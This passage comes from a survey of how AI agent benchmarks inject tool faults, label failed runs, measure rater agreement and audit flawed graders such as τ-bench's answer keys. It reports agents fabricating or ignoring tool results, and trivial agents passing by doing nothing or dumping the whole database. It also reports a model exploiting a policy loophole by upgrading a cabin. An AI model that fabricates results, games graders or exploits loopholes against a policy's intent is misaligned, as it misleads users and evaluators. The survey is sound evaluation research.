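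In all three settings, the grading compares the final database with the correct one and, in seven of the tasks, also checks the agent's statements. A reference sequence would be hard to use because the agent makes tool calls in one setting and only sends messages in the others.

| Model | Agent has the tools | Vega has the tools | Six participants have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 76% | 13% |
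| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80% | 76% | 65% |

Splitting the tools among six participants clearly hurt GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The two newer models each scored about 11 points lower than in the Vega setting, but with 18 tasks and three attempts at each, the drop could be due to chance.

The models' scores are close when the agent has the tools, and GPT-5.2's small lead is too uncertain to mean much. With six participants, the same model is far behind. Hsu and Lu estimate that confirming the largest difference between models would take about 104 tasks in the first setting and only about 6 in the last. They calculated this after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive, but it illustrates how an easy setting can hide large differences.

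This experiment doesn't show which change caused the drop. Going from Vega to six participants also introduced specialised roles, refusals and dead ends, and removed the description of who could do what. Real colleagues would usually tell the agent whom to ask. Hsu and Lu suggest another setting that gives the agent a list of each participant's responsibilities. If scores recovered, the main difficulty would be finding the right participant.

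The traces suggest that at least part of the difficulty comes after the agent contacts a participant. Every model contacted most of the participants it needed, but GPT-5.2 got only 27% of them to act, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6-sol. In 94 of the 118 failed runs with six participants, nobody tried to change the records. In 72 of the 118, the agent contacted a participant who had information it needed but never obtained all of that information.

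Even this doesn't show that the agents asked bad questions, because the participants are also language models and may have answered incorrectly or refused a reasonable request. Hsu and Lu didn't check the participants' replies, so they can't tell how much of the problem came from the agents and how much from the participants.

### How often the faults occur in real use

An experiment of this kind measures how much a disturbance hurts when it occurs. To decide what to fix, a developer also needs to know how often it occurs:

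expected loss = how often the disturbance occurs × drop in success when it does

In *ToolRobustBench*, disturbed outputs lowered the success rate by 52 points and disturbed interfaces by 6. But if a company's tools had confusing names in one task out of five and faulty outputs in one out of a hundred, the names would lower the overall success rate by about 1.2 points and the outputs by about 0.5, so the company should fix the names first. None of the four main studies measured how often these problems occur.

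The injected faults may also differ from real ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that their local tools have no logins, rate limits or lasting side effects. In ToolBench-X, a language model wrote the tools and the faults, and reviewers removed tasks that had no route to the answer, so giving up is always wrong in that benchmark. In real use, an agent sometimes has to stop and tell the user that a service isn't working.

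*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that some faults occur in benchmarks with live tools, such as *MCP-Atlas*, without anyone injecting them. But an evaluator who finds such a fault doesn't automatically have a matching run without it.

Several studies have counted the errors agents run into when none are injected. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, 11.0% of terminal commands failed, compared with 5.2% of calls to a database of company filings and 0.3% of file operations. Agents recovered from most of these errors. They had written the failing commands themselves, so many of the errors were probably their own mistakes rather than faults in the tools. The causes also vary by tool, so a set of injected faults that is realistic for one agent may be unrealistic for another. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), most failed file operations involved a missing file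 or path, while every failed call to a messaging or state tool was a runtime error.

Visible errors don't seem to explain most failed tasks. In *EmailBench* (2026), between 94.1% and 99.7% of tool calls had no observed failure, depending on the model, but agents completed a much smaller share of the tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar error rates in successful and failed tasks.

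These counts leave out silent faults, because a tool that returns a plausible wrong value appears to have worked. Kraishan's agents missed such faults much more often than explicit errors. A company would have to compare a sample of its tools' results with the correct values to learn how common silent faults are.

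## Labelling where failed runs went wrong

When researchers inject a fault into a tool, they know where the problem began. In an ordinary failed run, someone has to read the trace to find out, and usually records the finding as a label, such as "wrong tool" or "misread the result".

Labels for failed runs can describe different things. The *symptom* is what an observer notices, such as an empty field or a wrong answer. The *earliest error* is the first step where the agent did something wrong. The *cause* is what would have to change for the run to succeed, and it may lie outside the agent.

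### The same query 254 times

In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, Armin Catovic (2026) describes how the company Funnel randomly assigned tasks for its internal data agent to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM responded more than twice as fast, but it averaged 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer to finish. In two runs, GLM repeated the same successful database query 113 and 254 times.

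In one of those runs, GLM was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. These queries only read data, so even 254 of them leave the records unchanged, and a final-state check wouldn't detect the problem. Searching for error messages wouldn't help either, because every call succeeded.

The repetition is the symptom, and the earliest error is probably the second call, when the agent requested a preview it had already seen. The cause is less clear. Catovic found unclear descriptions of what the tools return, no safeguard against repeated calls, and saved instructions that named tables that didn't exist. Opus overcame most of these problems, so the model mattered too. Either a better tool description or a better model might have prevented the loop. Catovic reports that GLM now works well at Funnel, but doesn't say which change made the difference.

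### Errors that the agent recovers from

Long traces often contain many errors, and some do no lasting damage. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs from 11 settings. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, they marked 295 errors, or nearly seven per run.

They therefore labelled each run in two passes. Annotators first marked every error, including those the agent later corrected. They then chose the *critical* error, the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. For one run, the older Who&When dataset had listed a problem with a web-browsing agent as the cause of failure. The system got past that problem by switching to an agent that reads files and failed only later, when it made up a file path, so fixing the first error wouldn't have saved the run.

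The last error can be misleading too. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another makes the decisive error at step 16 when comparing two rankings, and the wrong count appears at step 19. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its model judge to choose the earlier step if a later one only repeats or spreads its mistake.

Both methods rely on a judge to predict what would have happened if the agent had got a step right. *HPFA* (2026) instead tests this by keeping everything before the suspect step, replacing that step and running the rest again. It defines the root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to success.

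This standard is better, but a rerun can also succeed by chance. If an agent passes a task 30% of the time, restarting a failed run from its first step will sometimes succeed even if that step was fine. As with injected faults, the evaluator needs repeated runs without the change for comparison.

Few studies label where failed runs went wrong, because even reading the traces takes a long time. Barke and colleagues averaged more than 20 minutes per trace and spent 62.5 hours in total. They attributed a third of 39 failed shop runs in τ-bench to missing information about what the user wanted, which may not have been the agent's fault. For Magentic-One, the most common label was misreading a tool's output, at 34%.

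### Values the model can't guess

*ToolFailBench*, from July 2026, makes labelling easier by controlling what the tools return. It has 1,000 tasks, split equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers. For example, it might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. A model that answers "$180" has clearly not used the result. The other 250 are control tasks, which the model should answer without a tool.

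The traces in this table are illustrations based on the benchmark's grading instructions.

| Label | What happens in the trace |
|---|---|
| Tool skipped | The user asks for a share price. The model writes that `get_quote` gives $180, but it never made the call. |
| Result ignored | The model calls `get_quote`, which returns $247.83, and answers $180. |
| Output fabricated | The model reports $247.83 and adds an analysts' target of $290, which `get_quote` doesn't return. |
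| Needless call | The user asks how dollar-cost averaging works, and the model looks up a share price before explaining it. |

A small model called GLM-4-9B behaved much as in the first case. It made no tool calls and sometimes presented its answers as though they came from a tool.

Three raters label each run. A rule classifier checks whether a call took place and whether the answer contains the returned value. Two model judges use the same definitions, but one follows a decision tree and the other gathers evidence before choosing a label. Each run gets the majority label. If all three raters disagree, which happened in 1.5% of cases, it gets the rule classifier's label.

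| Model | Clean use | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Output fabricated | Control tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 8.9% |
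| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Grok-4.3 had the highest clean-use rate of the 19 models, at 86.33%, but its lead over another Grok model could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are similar in size, scored 89 points apart on the control tasks because Llama called a tool in 78% of the tasks that didn't need one. They were only 16 points apart on the tasks that did need a tool. Any tool call fails a control task, so Llama's explanations may still have been right, and the harm to a user might be no more than a delay.

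On average, the 19 models failed 19.3% of the tool tasks by skipping a tool, 4.8% by ignoring a result and 0.9% by fabricating one. Skipped tools made up more than three quarters of these failures, although the finance instructions, for example, tell the model not to answer such questions from memory.

However, the label is broader than its name suggests. It includes refusals, and the judges are also instructed to apply it when the *expected* tool is missing from the trace. Two of the finance tools can return the yield on a ten-year US Treasury bond, so a model that chose the unexpected one could get the right figure and still count as having skipped the tool. Comparing runs with a reference sequence causes the same problem.

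Ignoring and fabricating are also hard to tell apart. The remembered price of $180 doesn't appear in the tool's result, so a strict judge could call it fabricated. The decision tree checks for fabrication first, so the order of the questions can determine the label, as it does in ThinkingBox.

The low rate of ignored results may be partly due to the instructions, which tell the model in capital letters that the tool's result is the truth. The rate also varied by subject, and the median model excluding the two Llamas ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, according to the rule classifier. Models may be more likely to rely on remembered share prices instead of a tool's result, but the finance values may also be easier to confuse.

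### Errors that occur together

A single label per run hides combinations of errors. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into more than 12,000 small tools and had models solve problems with them. People then read 100 failed traces per model and gave each trace as many of these nine labels as applied:

- The initial plan was wrong or incomplete.
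- The agent chose an unsuitable tool or overlooked a suitable one.
- It called a tool that didn't exist.
- It gave a tool the wrong value.
- It wrote a call in an invalid format.
- It reasoned wrongly or contradicted a result.
- It carried on without taking in a tool's result.
- It repeated an identical call.
- It never gave a final answer.

Some of these labels, such as the last two, describe symptoms. A faulty plan is closer to a cause.

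To study how the errors combine, Choi and colleagues calculated the share of traces with one error that also had another:

P(a | b) = traces with both errors / traces with error b

The percentage of overlap between two errors depends on which error's traces are used as the total. Suppose 40 of 100 failed traces contain a wrong value, 10 contain an invalid format, and 8 contain both. Then 80% of the traces with an invalid format also have a wrong value, but only 20% of those with a wrong value also have an invalid format.

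For Llama 3 8B, choosing an unsuitable tool was a fairly isolated error when only the right tools were available. It accompanied more of the other errors when the researchers added distractors, and nearly all of them when they removed the right tools. They interpret this as a sign that bad tool choice had become part of a broader breakdown.

A simpler explanation is that almost any call uses an unsuitable tool once the right ones are gone, and Llama made calls on 93% of those problems. A label that applies to nearly every failed trace will occur together with everything else, whether or not it has any influence. Comparing each figure with the label's overall frequency would help to separate the two explanations. Choi and colleagues describe the patterns as associations rather than causes, and they don't report how well the annotators agreed.

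### Judging one step at a time

People can't read every trace, so developers would like models to find the errors. A common approach is to give a model the whole trace and ask where the run went wrong. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) instead have a model judge each step separately.

The judge scores every model response from 1 to 5 on its reasoning and on how well it follows instructions, and every tool call on whether it served its purpose. A low score flags the step. Other checks cover problems across the whole run, such as repeated calls or missing information.

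The researchers tested this in May 2026 on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The traces come from two older benchmarks, GAIA for research questions and SWE-bench for software repairs. GPT-5.4 is the judge for every result in the table.

| | Location accuracy, GAIA | Location accuracy, SWE-bench | Category F1, GAIA | Category F1, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each step | 82.3% | 86.0% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
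| Reading the whole trace | 29.2% | 7.0% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

When given the whole trace, the model could often identify the kind of error but rarely where it occurred. Traces from SWE-bench are especially long, and almost a quarter of them didn't fit into the model's input.

Location accuracy here is precision, the share of flagged steps that people had also marked, so a judge could score well while missing many errors. Judging each step also takes many more model calls, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation. All the researchers work for Deepchecks, the company that developed the framework.

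One of Madvil and colleagues' own examples shows a weakness of judging a single step on its own. An agent has to find two figures in a YouTube video, fails, and makes them up. The judge gives the final step 2 out of 5, and they count this as catching the fabrication. But in the explanation printed with the score, the judge praises the answer for stating the figures correctly. The check on the whole run gives the right reason for a low score, that no tool result supports the answer.

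The human labels aren't fully reliable either. In one trace, the agent makes the same malformed call to a page-scrolling tool in four consecutive steps. TRAIL's annotators placed the error at the tool, where the symptom appeared, in the first two steps and at the model, which wrote the call, in the other two. A judge that always blamed the model would disagree with half of these labels.

In another trace, the agent searched twice, simplifying the query the second time as the tool had suggested. The annotator wrongly described this as wastefully repeating a search with empty input.

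### Which failure types recur

A failure type is more convincing when researchers using different tasks and lists of labels keep finding it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026) synthesises 27 papers and groups their more than 60 error categories into six clusters. Some papers count towards more than one cluster.

| Cluster | Papers | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
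| Wrong tools and arguments | 6 | Separate studies with overlapping categories |
| Losing track in long tasks | 6 | Several benchmarks, including web and software tasks |
| Failing to satisfy several constraints at once | 5 | Largely one travel-planning benchmark and work that builds on it |
| Poor coordination between agents | 2 | Mostly the 14 categories of one study |
| Unsafe actions | 2 | One study of vague instructions and one of instructions planted by attackers |
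| Faulty measurement | 4 | Audits of benchmarks, so not a type of agent failure |

The first two clusters have the best support. Two independent lists of tool errors both include choosing the wrong tool and passing wrong or invented arguments. Studies of long tasks describe agents that forget their goal, reread files and repeat calls, much as GLM did at Funnel. The detailed breakdown of coordination failures depends heavily on how one team defined its categories.

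Even the agreement between studies depends partly on how researchers group failures. Albayaydh and colleagues put invented function names and wrong numbers of calls in one category because they saw both as failures to identify the tool, although an agent can call the right tool too many times. They acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

A type of error can also be missing from a study's results because the study had no label for it. One of the two lists of tool errors has seven types, none of which covers misreading a result. Misreading is common in studies that do have a label for it, including *MCP-Atlas* and the study by Barke and colleagues.

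### How far the raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement as *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows why correcting for chance matters. A model judge and a set of rules each decided whether the tool results supported the answers in 1,917 traces. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but the κ was only 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rules 20.9%, and two raters who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time.

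The figures in *AgentLTL* don't fit its interpretation of the judge as a stricter version of the rules. If the judge had accepted only answers that also passed the rules, the two would have agreed 85.5% of the time.

Judges and people agree most about whether something specific happened. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), agreement (κ) was between 0.84 and 0.92 for whether an agent had reached a subgoal. In *ToolTurns* (2026), it was 0.68 for whether the task succeeded and 0.53 for the quality of the conversation.

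Even people often find it hard to agree on why a run failed. Two human panels labelled 182 failed runs for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) and reached a κ of 0.66. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial agreement was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases fell on the boundary between labels. In the full study, a person and a model reached 0.72 and 0.81 on the names of the failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that labels are easier to agree on when a failure leaves concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report.

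Clear definitions seem to help annotators agree. Those in *AgentRx* had nine mutually exclusive categories and a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and their average κ was 0.89, although on only 30 traces. But instructions can also lower agreement. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a judge reached a κ of 0.48 on timeouts with the original definition. A longer definition, with an instruction to put timeouts first, lowered κ to 0 because the judge never chose the label.

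*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) points out that low agreement between a judge and a person may come from an unclear category rather than a bad judge, and that a second person has to label the same cases to find out.

### What the disagreement does to the percentages

Mistaken labels don't always cancel out in the totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship for correct and incorrect answers, and it works the same way for a failure label:

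reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 5% of failed runs involve a fabricated result. A judge recognises 90% of them but also applies the label to 10% of the other failed runs. The reported share is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%, nearly three times the true figure. Rare labels are especially prone to this overcounting because there are so many other runs to mislabel.

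The same equation can correct the result if the two rates are known:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Researchers need a human-labelled sample to estimate the rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, they need about 200 labelled cases to estimate the true share to within roughly five percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the rates may differ between the models under test, and that when two models are close, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

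*ToolFailBench* has no human labels, so nobody can make this correction for it. Its three raters had an overall κ of 0.69, and the choice of rater changes the results. The average clean-use rate is 71.0% under the rules alone and 75.0% under the vote, and one model judge gave scores about six points lower than the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks above Qwen3.5-27B under the vote but below it under the rules.

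The 89-point gap between Llama and Qwen is far too large for such disagreements to explain, and it depends mainly on whether the model made a call, which the trace shows. The fabrication rates are much less certain, and Grok-4.3's 0.13% corresponds to a single task.

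## Auditing the graders

A label for a failed run is useful only if the run really failed. Faults in a benchmark can cause false fails and false passes. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench because several teams have checked its tasks and published corrections.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal state | The answer key includes compensation that the airline's policy forbids | An agent that follows the policy fails |
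| Several legitimate outcomes | A booking can include no bags or three free ones, but the key accepts only one of these | An agent that chooses the other fails |
| Nothing to change | The customer asks for a refund that the policy rules out | An agent that never replies passes |
| Misleading simulated user | The user ends the conversation before the agent can act | A good agent may fail, or a bad one may pass |
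| Check too loose or too strict | A text search accepts a reply that contains the whole database | An agent that can't find the answer passes |
| Grader that never runs | The conversation ends in a way that doesn't trigger grading | The software records a failure |

### Wrong keys and vague instructions

Working for Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 50 airline and 115 shop tasks in τ-bench for *SABER*. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy and issuing that exact amount. In a shop task, the answer key included exchanging a product for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option.

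Some answer keys omitted every tool call the task required. In one task, the customer wants to move a trip to another date and pay with a particular card. The original key had no calls, so an agent that moved the trip failed and one that did nothing passed.

Other answer keys were correct but too narrow. Where the policy allowed either no bags or three free bags, Cuadron and colleagues replaced the single answer with a list of acceptable answers. This works when there are only a few alternatives and someone thinks of them all.

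They also found that 31 of the airline instructions and 53 of the shop instructions lacked necessary details, such as which of a customer's two credit cards to use when the answer key accepts only one.

Simulated users also make mistakes even when their instructions are clear. While testing τ²-bench, Sierra found simulated users that ended conversations too early or left out constraints. An early ending can also turn a fail into a pass, as in Cao and colleagues' trace of Sophia Taylor's cancelled trip. According to Yao and colleagues, the original τ-bench software has an optional setting in which a second model checks each of the simulated user's replies and can trigger a new one. This check might catch an invented fact, but it can't supply a detail that the task's author left out.

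### An agent that does nothing

The corrected key for the delayed flight contains only lookups, so an agent that never replies to the customer passes the database check.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how common this problem was in the original tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o had passed.

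The real agents compare even worse when they have to succeed repeatedly. Doing nothing always gives the same result, so the empty agent's pass^4 is also 38%. In early airline results from Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o had a pass^4 of 20.0% and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 22.5%.

A good agent also passes these tasks, by looking up the reservation and refusing for the right reason, so the real agents' scores were not necessarily 38 points too high. But a pass doesn't distinguish that agent from one that refuses everything or one that crashes.

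Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because the grader searches the reply's text for the required facts, and a reply with the entire database includes them.

They used these findings and earlier audits to write the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. Its three parts cover whether only an agent with the intended ability can solve a task, whether a pass means the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report the benchmark's weaknesses. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with the tasks, seven had problems with the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

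The grading errors went in both directions. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, one task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the model judge accepted it. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Overly strict checks can be just as damaging on newer benchmarks. In *DynamicMCPBench*, human reviewers overturned half of the fails they examined.

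### An upgrade that counted as a failure

An agent can also find a correct solution that the task's author didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes an airline task from τ²-bench in which this happened:

1. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later.
2. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the task's author expected the agent to refuse. The goal database is therefore the same as the starting database.
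3. Claude Opus 4.5 notices that the policy lets any customer change cabin, including those in basic economy. It also lets customers in other cabins change their flights.
4. The agent upgrades the ticket to a higher cabin and then moves the flights. This costs the customer more but produces the trip they wanted.
5. The grader finds a different cabin and different flights in the database, so the run fails.

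The policy as written permits both changes, so this is a false fail, and the grader would have passed an agent that ignored the customer.

Anthropic's announcement calls the solution "legitimate", while its system card, a longer report on the model's abilities and risks, says the solution follows the letter of the policy but not its spirit. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an airline might be happy to sell an upgrade, or it might have meant to stop these customers from changing their flights by any method.

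When Anthropic changed the policy to explicitly rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using the loophole. Test writers can therefore either clarify the policy, which would make it fair to fail an agent that still uses the loophole, or accept both outcomes. Expecting agents to guess what the airline intended is harder to defend. Opus 4.5 also got around the rule by cancelling reservations and booking new ones, which Anthropic counts as another loophole, but some of Cuadron and colleagues' corrected tasks require agents to cancel and rebook.

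### How far the corrections moved the scores

Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original and corrected tasks, averaging three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. Part of its higher score may come from clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as the grading fairer. GPT-5 and Claude also swapped places on the shop tasks, but their corrected scores are close enough that this could be chance.

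The faults also affected conclusions about how to improve agents. *SABER* is a set of safeguards that includes asking the user to confirm each write call. It raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by 3.1 on the corrected ones. Cuadron and colleagues say the gains are consistently larger on the corrected tasks. This is true of the other two models' airline scores but not of GPT-5's.

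Anthropic made a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks. Scores rose from 70.1% to 87.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 63% to 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost tied on the original tasks but more than 10 points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since its newest model gained the most, but it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's developers, so others could check them.

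Sierra says its March 2026 release, τ³-bench, included several of Anthropic's fixes and many from Amazon's audit. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the release substantially changed the grading of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. He applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs from four older sets of results, and 77 verdicts changed, in both directions. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

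These changes are much smaller than those in the table, probably in part because Liu regraded old conversations. Regrading can correct a verdict, but it can't show what an agent would have done with clearer instructions.

A later correction to the banking tasks, version 1.0.1, moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries. No pass became a fail in the runs Liu checked.

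Regrading old runs can also introduce errors. When Liu regraded four sets of telecom results, the software failed to recognise the type of agent that had produced them and rebuilt the environment without the tools for the customer's phone. Every replayed call to those tools failed, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software still printed a score for each set, and nothing in the scores showed that they were wrong.

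A score therefore means little without the benchmark version. Published airline scores for Opus 4.5 include 70.1% and 87.8% from Anthropic and 84.0% collected by Fei and colleagues. Anthropic's system card also gives two figures for the original score, 70.1% in a table and 67.9% in a footnote. The lower figure would put Opus 4.5 slightly behind Sonnet 4.5 instead of slightly ahead.

### What the saved runs showed

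The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton, publishes the traces behind its scores. Its own team and outsiders used these traces to find problems they could not have seen from the scores alone.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes using a language-model tool to search the traces for problems. The search showed that τ-bench's official "few-shot" agent, which sees worked examples before it starts, had been given examples from the test itself. The leaderboard's team removed all of this agent's results in December 2025, according to its page *TAU-bench Airline*.

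The leaked examples didn't help every model. Liu calculated from the withdrawn traces that GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the examples and 29% in the standard tool-calling harness, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% with them and 38% in the standard harness. Removing the results was still right, because nobody could tell which passes came from the leaked examples.

Liu found another problem by checking which runs had been graded. The leaderboard ran nine models in both the tool-calling harness, which was written for τ-bench, and a general-purpose one called Generalist. On the 41 airline tasks whose keys include a lookup or a change to the records, Generalist scored 13 points lower than the tool-calling harness. The flexibility of a general-purpose agent appeared to lower its performance considerably.

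τ-bench grades a run only when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated user sends an end marker. Generalist often finished by sending a closing message that the user hadn't asked for. The simulated user usually didn't answer it with the end marker, and Generalist took no further steps. As a result, only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for the tool-calling harness. The software recorded the ungraded runs as failures.

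When Liu graded the missing runs, Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap disappeared. Most of the increase came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the records unchanged, so it is weak evidence that Generalist did those tasks well. The comparison is still fairer, because the other harness already got credit for such runs. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing runs on those tasks included the required write call, so the leaderboard had been recording real successes as failures.

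The traces were also faulty. τ-bench's grader produces the goal database by running the calls in the key through the same software that the agent used, which adds them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's calls in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. A person or model judge who labelled errors from these lists would partly be evaluating the grader's calls.

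The leaderboard also reported wrong costs because it counted some model calls twice, and 70 of 134 runs showed exactly double the true cost. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. The maintainers confirmed all three problems and added warnings to the site, but they hadn't corrected the published numbers by early November 2026.

### Broader and harder tasks

A benchmark can grade every run correctly and still be misleading if its tasks are too similar. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Matter of TASTE* that tasks end up too similar because people usually write a scenario first and then work out which tools it needs. These tasks use only the tool combinations that their writers happened to think of.

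The number of possible combinations is enormous. With the 15 tools in the original τ-bench shop, there are about 171 million sequences of seven calls. Most make no sense, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it, so a benchmark doesn't need to cover them all. Keren and colleagues instead try to find a varied set of plausible ones:

1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools. A language model judges whether each could solve a realistic request, and the statistical model learns from its verdicts.
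2. A program groups 2,000 of the sequences by similarity and picks a typical one from each group.
3. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each sequence.
4. Another agent tries to solve the task with hints from the key. The hints give the calls in random order with some arguments missing. If the agent fails, the task is regenerated.
5. The system makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative or by adding a fully booked flight on the right route.

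This method produced new versions of τ²-bench's airline, shop and telecom tasks. One measure of variety is the share of short tool combinations in the keys that are unique. It rose by up to 111%, so the original tasks repeated the same patterns much more often. This comparison doesn't measure what share of all useful combinations either benchmark covers.

Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks and between 28% and 61% on the new ones. Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often don't reflect a robust ability to solve tasks. The drop supports this, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar tool combinations, because the customers and records also became harder to deal with.

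Some of the new failures may also be false fails. Solving a task with hints shows that the expected outcome is possible, but not that it is the only correct one. Making the customer vaguer could bring back the problem that Cuadron and colleagues fixed, where an agent cannot know which of two credit cards the answer key requires.

### Four runs for testing a grader

Benchmark builders can catch many of these faults before testing any model, by giving the grader a few runs whose correct verdicts they already know. For the quiet-room task, the runs could look like this:

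| Run | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference solution | Pass | The tools, records or checks don't work |
| Does nothing | Fail | The task gives credit for no work |
| Opens the ticket first and skips the customer profile | Pass | The checks are too strict |
| Follows the reference solution but also cancels another guest's booking | Fail | The checks ignore side effects |

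The checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes similar requirements. OSWorld, for example, didn't meet the one about side effects, because its checks covered only the records relevant to each task.

Running the reference solution through the grader is a weak test if the grader creates the goal state from that same solution. In τ-bench, the key that gave the customer a forbidden $150 certificate would have passed, because it also put the certificate in the goal database. A second person should solve the task from the request and the policy, without seeing the key. A program could also check the key's write calls against the policy, as Rabinovich and colleagues do with an agent's calls.

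The empty run is harder to handle when the correct response is to refuse. The builder can require the agent to look up the relevant record and explain the refusal. Alternatively, the builder can add a matching task in which the policy allows the request, so that an agent that always refuses fails one of the two.

The alternative route should differ from the reference in more than the order of its lookups. If the policy allows more than one outcome, each needs its own test run. Builders won't think of every route, as the Opus 4.5 case shows, so they also have to read failed runs by strong models. Tasks that every model fails are a good place to start. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, corrected 28 tasks in May. In one, the instructions specified one database language while the tests required another. After the corrections, no task remained unsolved.

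Builders should repeat all four runs in every harness they use, and again whenever the grader changes. Running the reference solution through Generalist could have exposed its grading problem early, because a correct run would have scored zero.
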